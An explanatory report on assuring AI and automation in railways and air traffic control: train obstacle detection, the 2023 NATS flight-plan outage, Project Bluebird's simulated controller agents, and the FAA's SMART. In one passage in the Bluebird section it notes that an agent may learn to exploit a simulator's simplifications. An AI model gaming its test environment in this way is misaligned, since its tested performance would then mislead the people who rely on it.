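For the concerns in the first four rows, Zeller and Schnitzer identify methods that can supply the evidence, though the project did not necessarily collect it. For example, they suggest addressing problems in operational data by testing on a track or in shadow mode, where the software runs on an ordinary train without controlling it. But *Safe.trAIn*, from the German standards institute DIN, describes a driverless system that the project developed as a concept and validated virtually.

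The four unproven concerns are especially important for rare conditions. The project used real and simulated data, and its virtual test field could run the software through scenarios too dangerous to stage. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the track detector and treats synthetic data as one of the detector's most critical concerns, along with wrong labels and lack of robustness. Researchers can measure differences between simulated and real images, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that these differences are harmless.

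Suppose a detector finds 9,950 of 10,000 people in simulated fog and 192 of 200 in real fog. Its combined miss rate is 0.6%, within the 1% target, but it misses 4% of the people in real fog. Developers should report the two results separately and base the safety claim on the real images, even though there are far fewer of them.

Handling corner cases requires a method for finding them within the operational design domain (ODD) and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes in service. The project could not sufficiently demonstrate either. It also did not address uncertainty or apply existing methods for detecting data drift, where conditions in service gradually move away from those in the training data.

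Zeller and Schnitzer set concept drift aside because, they write, a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for the shape of a person. New kinds of vehicle and clothing can still change the images the system receives, but this is data drift, which remains on the list of unproven items.

### Looking inside the model

The project also tried to find out whether the models gave the right answers for the right reasons. One method produces a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. The researchers compared this map with the true position of the track, using

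overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either.

If the track covers 1,000 pixels, the important region covers 800, and they share 600, the score is 600/1,200, or 0.5. Nobody has established what score is good enough for a train.

Another method tests whether a model has learned particular concepts. The project's obstacle model had learned both "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", but the two concepts had identical scores. Zeller takes this as a sign that the model relies on something they have in common. That could be the presence of any object on the rails, which would be useful, or a background feature in the training images, which could make the model miss an obstacle in a different setting.

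The project developed a monitor called PROWL to detect unfamiliar objects. It stores typical image features for each kind of object in the ODD and flags image regions that do not match any of them. In examples Zeller presents, it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that test. It also flagged parts of a person in an unusual pose. Separating unknown objects from harmless background is still difficult, and this kind of monitor cannot flag an object that fog hides completely.

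### What the assessors found

Three of Germany's technical inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, took part in safe.trAIn. TÜV NORD's final report, *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, concludes that the system does not yet meet its functional requirements, especially the detection range of 600 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² after a two-second delay could stop within that range from about 118 km/h.

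VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists all three inspection companies as members of the consortium, so their work was not an outside check on the project. Fraunhofer IKS describes it as a conceptual assessment, which is much less than approval to run a train. The example safety case covered only some functions. The project therefore produced a plausible structure for a safety argument, but important parts of the evidence were still missing.

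### From missed images to a hazard rate

safe.trAIn did not calculate how often its train would hit something. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, did so for a hypothetical driverless freight train that uses only cameras. They set the limit at 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, arguing that a collision between a freight train and an obstacle endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train.

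Their design starts with two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Published results suggested that neither channel would get its miss rate below 2%, so they assumed 4% for their main example.

To check the network's miss rate, they propose dividing obstacle images into classes that the network treats alike, then drawing test images at random until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of coupons by buying random packets. With k equally common classes, the average number of draws is

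k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

or about 519 for 100 classes. If many more draws produce no obstacle outside the known classes, the testers can conclude that any overlooked kind must be rare. Rare kinds still take a lot of images, however. One that makes up a thousandth of the collection needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of appearing, and one that is missing from the collection will never appear.

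The two channels form a module, which reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The train carries three such modules and brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. The probability that all three miss the same obstacle is then 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train encounters an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day. The hazard rate is therefore

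(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times lower than the limit. For one module alone, the same inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which would roughly fit one event a day, but this discrepancy does not affect the result for three modules.

The design seems to tolerate very poor detectors. If every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the calculated hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still just within the limit. The rate is this low almost entirely because the calculation multiplies six small probabilities together, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

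Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 allows this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults. A weakness that a network develops in training is systematic, because the network will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same image. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for this part of the safety case.

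### Fog in both cameras

Suppose that a train with one two-channel module meets 10,000 obstacles, 100 of them in fog that hides the obstacle from both cameras.

| Conditions | Obstacles | Misses per channel | Misses by both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 396 | 16 |
| Fog | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 496 | 116 |

Each channel misses 4.96% of obstacles overall. An assessor who multiplied the two rates would expect about 25 obstacles to be missed by both channels. The actual number is 116, and 100 of those are in fog.

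Adding the other two modules removes almost all the misses in clear weather but none in fog. If all the events in the freight train calculation were obstacles and 1% of them occurred in such fog, the hazard rate would be (2/24) × 0.01, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is more than 8,000 times the limit and about 2.4 million times the rate calculated without fog.

Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect fog because consecutive images would look the same and contain no recognisable shapes. The system would then report a fault and the train would make an emergency stop, so they need to assume independence only in the remaining conditions. But this check would have to catch about 99.99% of the fog in the example. If it caught 99%, the hazard rate would still be 83 times the limit.

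The check is also likely to work best in the thickest fog. In thinner fog, a camera may show the first 100 metres of track clearly. The image would pass the check because it contains recognisable rails and changes as the train moves, even though a person 600 metres away is invisible.

Fog can cause dangerous failures even when it only partly blinds the cameras. Suppose that in the foggy 1% of cases each of the six channels misses half of the obstacles, independently of the others. All six then miss one foggy obstacle in 64, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Multiplying the channels' average miss rates, now 4.46% each, would give an estimate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 20,000 times too low, because fog makes all six channels worse at the same time.

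To test whether the channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues use a standard statistical test to compare which pixels each channel relies on. This could reveal that two channels process images similarly, but channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together if fog hides the whole person. A better test would count how often both channels miss the same obstacle in each kind of weather.

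A sensor that works in fog would help much more than another camera. With the fog check at 99%, a radar that missed no more than about 1.2% of obstacles in fog would bring the example within the limit, provided its misses were independent of the check's. Lidar may not be enough, because its range was short in dense fog in tests by Bijelic and colleagues. Radar's low resolution makes it harder to tell a person from a signal post or to decide which track the person is on.

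The train can also measure how far ahead it can follow the rails and limit its speed so that it can stop within that distance. With the higher braking rate, the limit is about 65 km/h for 200 metres and 19 km/h for 25 metres. Passengers would be late, but the train would depend much less on recognising fog correctly. It could still miss a dark object against a dark background at the edge of what it can see.

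Other conditions can also affect several sensors. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, a 2022 report by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, mentions snow, mist, dust and a low sun in line with the rails, which can saturate a camera. Dirt on one lens is easier to deal with, because a second camera will usually have a clear view.

### The 120 km/h limit

In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues considered driverless freight trains, metros and trams certifiable but ruled out high-speed trains, because they expected reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. Peleska and colleagues repeated the limit in December 2023. The limit comes from a 2021 review of the field and reflects a lack of published failure probabilities for faster trains, rather than evidence that detection fails above 120 km/h.

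Neither the hazard rate calculation nor safe.trAIn justifies a higher limit. The calculation takes the miss rates as inputs, and TÜV NORD found that safe.trAIn's system had not met the detection range needed for roughly that speed. The limit may even be too high for freight trains. A train braking at 0.5 m/s² can stop within a detection range of 600 metres only if it is travelling at about 85 km/h or less. A safety claim should state the detection range and braking rate along with the speed.

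### When any channel can stop the train

A system that brakes when any of six channels reports an obstacle will also brake for every false alarm. If each channel gave one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about once every 167 hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would make about 3,000 such stops a year.

Requiring sensors to agree can reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss real intrusions. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small prototype with a passive infrared sensor, which responds to body heat, and an ultrasonic distance sensor. The infrared sensor alone detected all 40 intrusions but gave 39 false triggers in 40 events. When both sensors had to agree, there were no false triggers, but the system detected only 34 of the 40 intrusions. Combining the sensors' confidence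 instead of requiring both to pass a fixed threshold raised the detection rate from 85% to 95%, still without false triggers.

The prototype clearly shows the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms, but forty events are too few to support a claim about a railway. An approval test would have to measure both with the same settings, since developers can improve either figure by making the other worse.

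### Trials at walking and cycling speeds

Railways have begun with slow trains. Haxthausen and colleagues describe French experiments at up to 25 km/h with a driver supervising. In Germany, the AutomatedTrain project aims to show that driverless trains can prepare themselves for service and run to and from the stabling tracks where they park. Its detection system monitors the track in zones, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the country's rail digitalisation programme. The system can respond with a warning sound or braking, depending on the zone in which it detects an object.

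Slow movements are a sensible first use for obstacle detection. A train at 25 km/h needs about 38 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s². At that distance, a person would appear about 170 pixels high in the camera from the earlier example, compared with 11 at 600 metres. The train could also keep running in some fog.

People close to the track are still a difficult case. A worker standing two metres from the danger area can walk into it in about a second and a half, while the train needs almost nine seconds to stop. The train cannot brake for everyone near the track, or it would hardly move in a busy depot, but it also cannot wait until someone steps out. Tests should vary how close people stand, which way they face and when they start walking, and should record unnecessary stops as well as dangerously late ones.

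Such trials can show that the sensors, software and brakes work together on a real train. They are poor evidence for faster services because they do not test detection at long range. Even at low speed, 50 correct stops out of 50 would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. The runs would also probably take place in reasonable weather with staff who knew what to do.

### Misread signals

Drivers also read signals. A train does not need to detect signals on lines that send it permission to move by radio or through the track, but many older lines have only coloured lights. Haxthausen and colleagues list collisions and derailments among the possible results of misreading a signal or missing a speed restriction. Even if the interlocking sets every route correctly, a collision can still happen if the train's detection system misreads a red light as green.

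Trains encounter signals much more often than obstacles, so the permitted error rate per encounter is lower for signals. If a train met one red signal an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would allow it to misread one in ten million. At two obstacles a day, the same limit would allow it to miss about one obstacle in 830,000.

A low sun could saturate two cameras at once, and fog can blind them both. Someone could also shine a light onto a signal that is switched off, and Haxthausen and colleagues suggest that a learned model might not recognise this attack. Their design compares two channels and triggers an emergency stop if they disagree, but this does not help if both channels detect the same false light.

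In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) add a separate program that checks the AI's signal readings while the train is running. They also apply formal verification to a model of the system that steers the train. Their demonstrator connects that model to the real AI and checker, so they can see whether a recognition error leads to an unsafe movement and look for weaknesses in the checker.

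Checking only the AI's detections may not reveal a signal that the AI has missed. Comparing the detections with a map can help. If the map shows a signal 300 metres ahead and the camera detects none, the train should slow down and prepare to stop. Testers can check this response by covering a signal, moving one without updating the map, and repeating both tests in low sun and fog.

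## Britain, 2023: the flight plan that stopped an air traffic system

On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over Britain. The system was conventional rule-based software with no machine learning. It was out of action for almost six hours, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. A train can stop when it can no longer detect the track, but aircraft have to keep flying when a computer that supports air traffic controllers shuts down.

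### What the system does for controllers

Before a flight, the airline files a plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. For flights through European airspace, EUROCONTROL checks the plan, adds more waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to each country that needs it. In Britain, a message switch passes it to a program called FPRSA-R, which extracts the British part of the route and converts it for an older system. That system supplies the details to controllers' workstations.

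Without these details, controllers may get calls from aircraft they have no information about. They then have to enter the data themselves while keeping the rest of their traffic apart.

### An exit point in North Dakota

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan fully complied with international rules, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the work of a panel that the regulator appointed. EUROCONTROL's file contained the airline's original route and a longer list with the added waypoints. FPRSA-R used both:

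1. In the longer list, it found the points where the flight would enter British airspace (APSOV) and leave it (SITET).
2. It looked for both in the airline's version, which included APSOV but not SITET. This was normal, because airlines do not have to name the exit point.
3. It tried the next waypoint after SITET, which was ETRAT. The airline's version did not include that either.
4. It tried the next one, DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The airline's version did include DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

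The program now had a flight that left British airspace almost six hours before entering it. Deauville was missing from the airline's version because it described that stretch as an airway between two other waypoints, GWC and LGL. If Deauville had not shared its code with another waypoint, the search would probably have ended correctly one step later, at LGL, which came straight after Deauville in the longer list.

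More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint. NATS's chief executive, Martin Rolfe, told a UK parliamentary committee that the system had probably handled thousands of plans with duplicate codes. NATS says in its final report that the failure required at least six conditions at once. For instance, the airline's version of the plan had to include the first DVL but neither the second nor the real exit point.

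NATS had given the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, a design guide that covered duplicate waypoints. The guide included a rule that the program should ignore any matching waypoint before the entry into British airspace, but the manufacturer left it out of the code.

### Two computers in 20 seconds

The impossible route caused a critical exception, an error the program had no other way to handle. The primary computer disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. Both had shut down within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival at 8:32 a.m.

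The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and was in a separate room, which protects against a broken disk or a power cut. But both computers ran the same software, so a flight plan that stopped one would also stop the other, or a third identical computer. Hong Kong's signalling contract had included terms meant to prevent shared failures of this kind.

A backup with different software might have processed the plan correctly. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but says cost is the main obstacle to using them more widely. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that uses them for flight plans. Separate teams could also make the same mistake if they worked from the same unclear document.

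It would take less work to keep the backup from receiving a plan that has just stopped the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed this way. The backup could then have kept processing all the other plans.

### Why restarting did not work

The message switch kept each plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had processed the plan. FPRSA-R shut down before it could confirm this one, so the switch sent the same plan again after every restart.

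Engineers had paused the flow of new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complex faults. But the bad plan was in a different queue, which the pause did not affect.

It was a public holiday, and the engineer with more detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home. He arrived at 11:47 and tried restarting the hardware. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, and 19 minutes later the company told staff to move the waiting messages into a separate queue.

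| Time | What happened | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers shut down | None |
| 11:00 | First restrictions took effect | 360 |
| 12:30 | Stored flight plans were about to run out | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightened the restrictions again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumed | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS began to ease the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions ended | None |

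Once the system was working again, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes.

### Was stopping the safe response?

NATS (2023) argued in its preliminary report that the software had failed safely, because stopping prevented incorrect data from reaching controllers. It later told the panel that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft said that the system must not lose any messages, because later updates to a flight depend on the original plan. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

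The panel accepted that the service had stayed safe, but said that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan. When the system stopped, staff had to take over all of its work. They could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 that the system processed in a typical busy hour. With seven terminals in use, that is about seven minutes per plan, so if only the Paris flight had needed manual handling, one person could have entered its plan in about that time. The aircraft was still four hours from British airspace.

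The older system held four hours of flight plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed speed, route or departure time. Staff concentrated on updating the plans of aircraft already in the air, so NATS had to limit departures. It could not hold back flights that had already taken off or that were coming from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions.

NATS's own tests later weakened its defence. In June 2024, an engineer ran the problem plan on the original 2018 version of the software, which detected the impossible route, sent the plan for manual handling and continued processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had left out this check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace. NATS had not known the check existed.

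Quarantining a plan was therefore practical, at least for this error. To allow for a fault that affects many plans, a system could quarantine them one at a time and stop only if, say, five fail within ten minutes. At 800 plans an hour, that would be about 4% of the plans received in that time. The system would also need to raise an alarm and set a deadline for each quarantined plan, because a forgotten plan could leave a controller with an unidentified aircraft.

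On the day of the failure, 5,592 flights operated in British airspace, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 that NATS had forecast. Cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours affected about 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Some passengers waited days for another flight, and some could not reach medicines they had packed in their suitcases. NATS acknowledges that restricting flights moves risk from the air to places such as crowded terminals, but its incident procedures do not include a comparison of the two risks.

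NATS estimated that handling 80% of the system's normal workload by hand would take about 200 extra staff, cost £10.75 million a year and cause more errors. Even if the extra staff prevented all the disruption, such a failure would have to happen every seven to nine years for them to pay for themselves. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified.

The Civil Aviation Authority had chosen not to audit the 2018 system or the 2021 rewrite because it thought a serious effect on safety was unlikely. The panel recommended that the authority also consider how much airspace capacity would remain in a backup mode.

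### Fifteen million successful plans

NATS said the system had processed more than 15 million plans over five years without both computers failing. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* restated this as a "one in 15 million chance".

By the rule of three, 15 million plans without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most one in five million, with 95% confidence. At three million plans a year, that rate would still mean a failure about every 20 months.

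The 15 million plans also went through different versions of the software, and the versions before the 2021 rewrite would not have shut down. According to the preliminary report, nobody could have filed such a plan before, because both computers had never failed together. That reasoning does not work for the earlier versions, which could have sent a similar plan for manual handling without anyone noticing its significance. NATS still says the earlier versions never received one, but does not explain how it knows.

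### Tests that could have found the fault

Both companies told the panel that testing could not reasonably have found this case. Tests of the 2021 version used more than 400,000 flight plans, including some with duplicate waypoints, but none of the plans met all six conditions. If one in 15 million plans in normal traffic meets them, a test set of 400,000 similar plans has about a 3% chance of including one.

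The design guide already described duplicate waypoints, so testers could have deliberately written a route with the same code before the entry to British airspace and after the exit. The panel had expected the companies to test this requirement. Nobody did, possibly because NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement.

A program that generates routes could also have found the fault if it often included unusual features. If each of the six conditions appeared independently in half of the routes, one route in 64 would meet all six, so 1,000 routes would contain about 16 such cases. If each appeared in only a tenth of the routes, one in a million would meet all six. One of NATS's suppliers, Well-Typed (2010), had already tested an air traffic analysis tool for NATS with QuickCheck, which generates random inputs and checks the results against stated properties.

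Checking properties means that testers do not need to know the correct answer for every route. Useful properties for FPRSA-R would include:

- The flight leaves British airspace after it enters.
- Changing the code of a waypoint in America does not change the British part of the route.
- Every plan produces either a usable route or a request for manual handling.
- A plan that causes an error does not stop the system from processing the next one.
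- The system can restart while that plan is still in the queue.

The last two are especially useful because testers can check them without having to think of the six conditions. They could cause an error while the system processes any plan, then send a normal plan and see whether it gets through. This would have revealed that the backup shut down for the same reason as the primary and that restarting did not clear the queue.

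Running the old and new versions on the same generated routes would have been another useful test in 2021. On a route like the one to Paris, the old version would have flagged the flight plan for manual handling, while the new one would have shut down.

Programmers can also make such faults less likely by the way they write the code. In *Domain structured programming (UK ATC meltdown)*, Haydon argues for rules that describe the flight itself, because rules about positions in a list can fail when two waypoints share a name.

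NATS first filtered out plans that met the six conditions, then in September 2023 installed a permanent correction that prevents the program from searching for an exit before the entry point. Other unforeseen errors could still shut the system down, so the Civil Aviation Authority said it would work with NATS to make sure the system keeps running when they occur.

### AI tools that use the same data

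Several of NATS's systems use flight plans to predict where aircraft will go and identify possible conflicts. An AI tool that advises controllers would probably need the same data. If new flight plans stopped arriving, the tool might keep giving advice based on old ones. An aircraft flying at 480 knots and running ten minutes late is 80 nautical miles from where its plan puts it. Testers should cut off the flight plan data and check that the tool warns controllers that its data is old and withdraws advice that depends on it.

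Running two copies of the same neural network would not protect against a bad input, because both would normally give the same output. Two networks trained separately on the same recorded traffic could also share a weakness, because any kind of route missing from the records would be new to both.

A neural network given an impossible route would not necessarily stop. It can produce an answer for almost any set of numbers, so it might return a plausible but wrong prediction. Conventional software would have to check the data before the network uses it and the network's advice before a controller sees it.

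A fault in a trained network would also be harder to correct. Frequentis Comsoft could add the missing rule to FPRSA-R, but engineers usually cannot insert a rule into a trained network. They would have to add a check outside it or retrain it. Retraining could change its output in other situations, so they would need to repeat the earlier tests as well as the one that had failed.

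## AI support for air traffic controllers: Project Bluebird and the FAA's SMART

Air traffic control involves two jobs that AI might support. Traffic managers decide hours or days ahead how many flights a stretch of airspace can take, and delay or reroute the rest. If they make a mistake, a controller can end up with too many aircraft. Controllers keep the aircraft in their own sector apart in real time, and their mistakes can bring two aircraft together within minutes.

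Project Bluebird, a British research project, develops AI agents that choose and issue a controller's instructions themselves, but only in simulation. SMART, which the FAA began using in September 2026, advises traffic managers about real flights. The Bluebird researchers have published detailed results for their agents, but the FAA appears to have published very little about how well SMART performs.

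### A simulated copy of London's upper airspace

NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter run Project Bluebird. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's simulator, a digital twin (a virtual copy of a real system that draws on data from it). The twin covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre, above 19,500 feet, and has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

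A user picks one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks until they come under the agent's control, when the twin starts to simulate them. Recorded aircraft cannot react, so if the agent hands over a flight at an unusual height, recorded traffic in the next sector will not make way for it.

Real aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently because of their weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's timing. The industry's standard model, BADA, ignores this variation and predicts a single path. It calculates the rate of climb roughly as

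rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × speed × f ÷ weight,

where f accounts for energy that goes into changing speed. The Bluebird model keeps this equation but learns some of its inputs from radar data. For a descending aircraft at height h, for instance,

drag(h) = average drag(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from the average, such as more drag at high altitude and less at low altitude. The twin draws the weights α at random for each aircraft, so every simulated descent is slightly different.

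Small errors in predicted thrust or drag matter. If a 60-tonne aircraft descends at a constant airspeed of 200 metres per second and drag exceeds thrust by 30,000 newtons, it loses about 2,000 feet per minute. If the excess is 10% larger than predicted, it loses about 2,200 feet per minute, and after five minutes it is 1,000 feet lower than predicted, which is the whole vertical separation between aircraft in this airspace.

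Pepper and colleagues tested the model on descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in the London sectors. Its airspeed error averaged 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for BADA, and its descent-rate error averaged 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009. An error of 566 feet per minute would still add up to 1,000 feet in less than two minutes if it persisted.

The researchers also compared the spread of simulated and real descents. On one measure, the time to reach the bottom of the descent differed by 31.8 seconds, which is roughly how far the simulated times would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones. The researchers set no pass mark for this figure.

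### Storms, emergencies and radio failure

The airspeed and descent figures come from one week in July 2019, and the model's training data covers July to September of that year. Even if the developers kept the test flights out of the training data, a test in the same season gives little evidence of how the model would perform in winter storms.

| Condition | What the twin can do | What is missing |
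|---|---|---|
| Storms | Use recorded winds and show rainfall | Storms that appear during a generated scenario; holding patterns |
| Radio failure | Run a case that someone has set up by hand | Automatic generation of varied cases |
| Emergencies, such as loss of cabin pressure | Run a case that someone has set up by hand | Emergency flights in the data, which the developers exclude |
| Unfamiliar traffic | Use physical limits to rule out impossible paths | Evidence of accuracy for aircraft and behaviour not in the data |

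When a storm closes an airport, aircraft often circle in holding patterns while they wait. A storm scenario without holding patterns therefore leaves out much of the controller's work.

As with fog, an overall score can hide poor results in storms. One test the developers propose is checking that the model's 95% range contains the real flight 95% of the time. Suppose that 1% of flights are in storms. If the range contains 95.5% of ordinary flights but only 45% of those in storms, the overall figure is still 95%. Testers should therefore hold back whole storm days and report the results for them separately. They could also use the excluded emergency flights as test cases, although there may be too few to measure a rate.

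*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that would warn agents when live traffic moves outside the conditions in the data. An agent could then hand control back to a person, but this would help only if the person had time to take over.

The project also uses large language models to write new traffic scenarios. GPT-5 placed up to 30 aircraft on a simplified map. In the tests of scenarios without conflicts, it met every requirement after automatic feedback on its mistakes. Those tests show that it follows instructions, but not that its scenarios resemble real traffic. Keane and colleagues treat that as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

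### An unfinished assurance argument

Keane and colleagues set out what the project would have to show before anyone could rely on the twin. Their overall claim is that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for training and testing agents. They divide this claim into four parts, with 11 main claims.

| Part | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Data | The data are relevant, detailed enough and free of corruption |
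| Virtual airspace | The twin represents and replays real traffic correctly and generates suitable new scenarios |
| Flight prediction | The twin matches the training college's simulator, predicts real flights well on average, and reproduces their variation |
| Agents | Information passes correctly between agent and twin, and testers can measure the agent's performance and understand its plans |

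Each part depends on the ones before it. If the recorded instructions are wrong, even a perfect prediction model will predict the wrong aircraft positions. The developers found that their data sometimes recorded "descend when ready" as "descend now". They use the radar tracks to work out when the pilot began to descend, and correct the label.

The authors do not yet claim that the twin meets the overall goal. Their argument is a list of the evidence they need and the standards that evidence should meet. It covers the twin's accuracy, not the safety of using an agent on real traffic.

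They also assume that they can assess the twin separately from the agents, though they acknowledge that the two could interact in unexpected ways. An agent may learn to rely on one of the twin's simplifications, much as the ACAS X table may have suited its designers' simulator too well. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed, but a real pilot could fly faster. An aircraft moving 20 knots faster over the ground than the twin predicted would close a five-mile gap to the aircraft ahead in 15 minutes. An accuracy test on average traffic might not reveal this, so testers should also run agents in a simulator with different simplifications.

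### Putting agents through a trainee's exam

Good controlling is hard to reduce to a score, because an agent that never lets aircraft get too close may still take risks or leave problems for the next sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the course that NATS gives new trainees.

The human course takes five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Agents can practise on the same exercises, but the developers keep the exam exercises hidden. In the exam, an agent controls traffic for three half-hour runs. Instructors watch and report on each run, and a certified assessor reads the reports and grades each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill.

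The project tested two agents. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with controllers, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan routes and heights. Neither is a learned model, although other Bluebird agents are.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
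| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades are the most informative result, because the assessors commented that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, which is at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if nobody says anything more. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and did not ensure separation in six cases.

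For example, suppose one aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude, and the agent predicts that they will pass six miles apart. If the agent clears the climb and the prediction is right, an automatic count of separation failures records nothing. But a stronger wind or a slow pilot could bring them within five miles. A careful controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they had passed, so that they would still be safe if the radio failed.

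Pepper and colleagues say that Hawk's second result was close to a pass and that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios. That assessment is generous, because Hawk failed the most important part of a beginners' exam. The exam also leaves out radio communication, human factors and several kinds of coordination, and a human who passes still has much more training ahead. Three runs without a loss of separation would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

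The method worked fairly well. In a separate experiment, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were about as consistent for agents as for people. The detailed feedback also helped the developers improve Hawk. Since the course has 12 versions of the exam, the developers could test an agent on a new one after each round of improvements to check that it has not just learned to avoid the mistakes in the last report.

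### Hostile aircraft and lost communication

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a different system, a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speeds. They used adaptive stress testing, the search method researchers applied to ACAS X, but let it control several aircraft at once.

Each run had 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. The network controlled most of them, and one, two or five were hostile. A second neural network learned to cause conflicts by speeding up or slowing down the hostile aircraft, which could not leave their routes. In some tests, up to ten other aircraft had lost communication and flew at a constant speed. The table gives the average number of aircraft in conflict per run.

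| Aircraft outside the network's control | Trained opponent | Opponent acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hostile | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 hostile | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 hostile | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| 1 hostile, 10 without communication | 8.09 | 7.28 |
| 5 hostile, 10 without communication | 13.12 | 9.27 |

With one hostile aircraft present, losing contact with ten others quadrupled the number of conflicts. A hostile aircraft that acted at random was almost as disruptive as a trained one. Loss of communication, an ordinary fault, mattered more here than the hostile aircraft's skill.

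The researchers then removed the hostile aircraft and put every aircraft under the network's control. They searched for minimum and maximum flying speeds that would cause trouble. The worst combination they found caused conflicts for 5.4 of the 30 aircraft, more than two and a half times as many as the trained opponent caused with one hostile aircraft. A different aircraft type could change the available speeds, so the network would need new tests even if nobody had altered it.

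These numbers can't be read as failure rates for real airspace, because all the aircraft were the same type and the network could not turn them or change their altitude, as a controller can. Guo and colleagues do not report a run with normal speed limits and no hostile aircraft, which would show how many conflicts the network allows under ordinary conditions. The experiment is more useful as a source of situations to test on better systems, especially combinations of lost communication and unusual speeds.

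### SMART goes into service

The FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026 at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, predicts where congestion will develop, and suggests changes to routes and schedules.

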